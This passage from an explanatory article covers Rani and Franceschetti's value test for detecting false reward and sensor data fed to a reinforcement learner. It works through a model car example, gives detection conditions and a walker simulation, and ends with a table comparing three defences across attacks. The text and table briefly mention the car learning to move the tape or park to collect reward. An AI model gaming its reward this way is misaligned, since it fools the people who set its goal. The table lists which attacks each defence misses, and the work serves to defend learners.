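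For example, suppose the model car is left of the centre and steers right. It really reaches the centre with probability 0.8, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 5. Otherwise it gets no reward and ends up in a state worth 3. With γ = 0.9, the correct Q is

0.8 × (1 + 0.9 × 5) + 0.2 × (0 + 0.9 × 3) = 4.94

Suppose the learner's estimates are exact but it allows for an error of 0.1, so its alarm threshold is 1.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

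| Attacker's estimate of the probability | Average value in the false data | Average deviation | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.38 | 0.56 | Yes |
| 0.78 | 4.88 | 0.06 | No |

An attacker who has studied the car carefully escapes. Rani and Franceschetti prove that their method can guarantee detection without false alarms, given enough observations, exactly when

Φ > 2 × (1 + γ) × ε

Φ is the smallest average deviation that the attacker's mistakes would cause for any state-action pair if the learner's estimates were exact. The factor of 2 accounts for the learner's own errors, which can cause a deviation of up to (1 + γ) × ε without an attack and can cancel the same amount during one. In the example, Φ would have to be more than 0.38.

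An attacker can also interfere only some of the time. If the attack is active for a fraction ν of the steps, its effect on the averages shrinks, and the condition becomes ν × Φ > 2 × (1 + γ) × ε. If Φ is 0.56, detection is guaranteed only for attacks that are active more than 68% of the time, though the learner may still detect less frequent ones.

The main result concerns learning time. To keep its advantage, the learner has to train for a time proportional to how long the attacker has watched, and no detection method can improve on that proportionality. For this method, the required training time grows in proportion to

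attacker's watching time × (1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³

The fraction depends heavily on the discount factor, γ. It is about 9 when γ is 0.4, the value in Rani and Franceschetti's simulation, but 3,610 when γ is 0.9. A learner that plans as far ahead as the model car could therefore need about 400 times as much training to keep up with the same attacker.

The simulation used a walker that could step left, stay or step right on a line of 11 positions, but sometimes stumbled. In one demonstration, the learner trained for 5,000 steps and the attacker watched for 1,000. The largest average deviation rose above the threshold during the attack and stayed below it otherwise. Rani and Franceschetti then ran 1,000 trials for each combination of training and watching times. The boundary between likely and unlikely detection was a straight line, as the theory predicts.

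The proof covers a fixed environment with a limited number of states and a learner with a known upper limit on its error. Rani and Franceschetti leave neural networks and gradual changes in the machine to future work. A worn tyre could raise the same alarm as an attacker, and a learner still in training would have large deviations even without an attack.

The test also works only if the training data is genuine. If the badly mounted position sensor was in place from the start, the learner's estimates fit its readings and the deviations stay small. They also stay small if the car learned to park or to move the tape during training.

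An attacker with a perfect model of the machine makes Φ zero, so this test can't detect them. Rani and Franceschetti cite a defence from earlier work that hides a small random signal in the commands. The car could add tiny random movements to its steering and check whether the position readings respond. A recording of an earlier drive would not show today's movements, even if someone had re-signed it with a stolen key.

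### Attacks and measures

The table compares three measures: signed records with sequence numbers and exact binding, comparison with an independent source such as a second sensor, and Rani and Franceschetti's value test. For the value test, the learner trained on genuine data unless the table says otherwise. "Prevented" means the attack can't have its intended effect, and "exposed" means the receiver can detect it.

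| Attack or fault | Signed and bound records | Independent source | Value test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a reward on the network | Exposed: the tag fails | Exposed: the reward doesn't fit the measured position | Exposed if the average reward changes enough |
| Someone delays rewards to shift them to later steps | Prevented: the labels don't match | Missed: the sensors still agree | Exposed if the wrong rewards change the averages enough |
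| Someone drops selected rewards | Exposed: the sequence has a gap, once a later record or checkpoint arrives | Exposed: there are more position readings than rewards | Exposed if the remaining rewards have a different average |
| A program never records an event | Missed: the numbering has no gap | Exposed: the other source has the event | Missed: the learner has no data about the event |
| A sensor's clock is wrong | Missed: the sensor signs the wrong time | Exposed, unless both clocks are wrong by the same amount | Exposed if wrong pairings change the averages enough |
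| A trainer chooses a harmful batch order | Missed: every record is genuine | Missed: the contents are correct | Missed: the averages don't depend on the order |
| Sound or light fools one sensor | Missed: the reading is false before signing | Exposed: the other sensor disagrees | Exposed if the false readings last long enough |
| Matching signals fool both sensors | Missed: both readings are false before signing | Missed: the sensors agree | Exposed if the attacker predicts the machine poorly |
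| A thief signs false readings with a stolen key | Missed until the owner revokes the key | Exposed: the other sensor disagrees | Exposed if the thief predicts the machine poorly |
| An honest worker signs wrong labels | Missed: the labels were wrong before signing | Exposed if a second worker labels the data correctly | Missed: a learner trained on these labels expects them |
| The learner moves the tape during training | Missed: the measured distance is correct | Exposed, if the other sensor doesn't use the tape | Missed: the learner's estimates include the trick |
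| The learner parks because the reward rule allows it | Missed: the record is correct | Missed: the car really is at the centre | Missed: the reward is what the learner expects |
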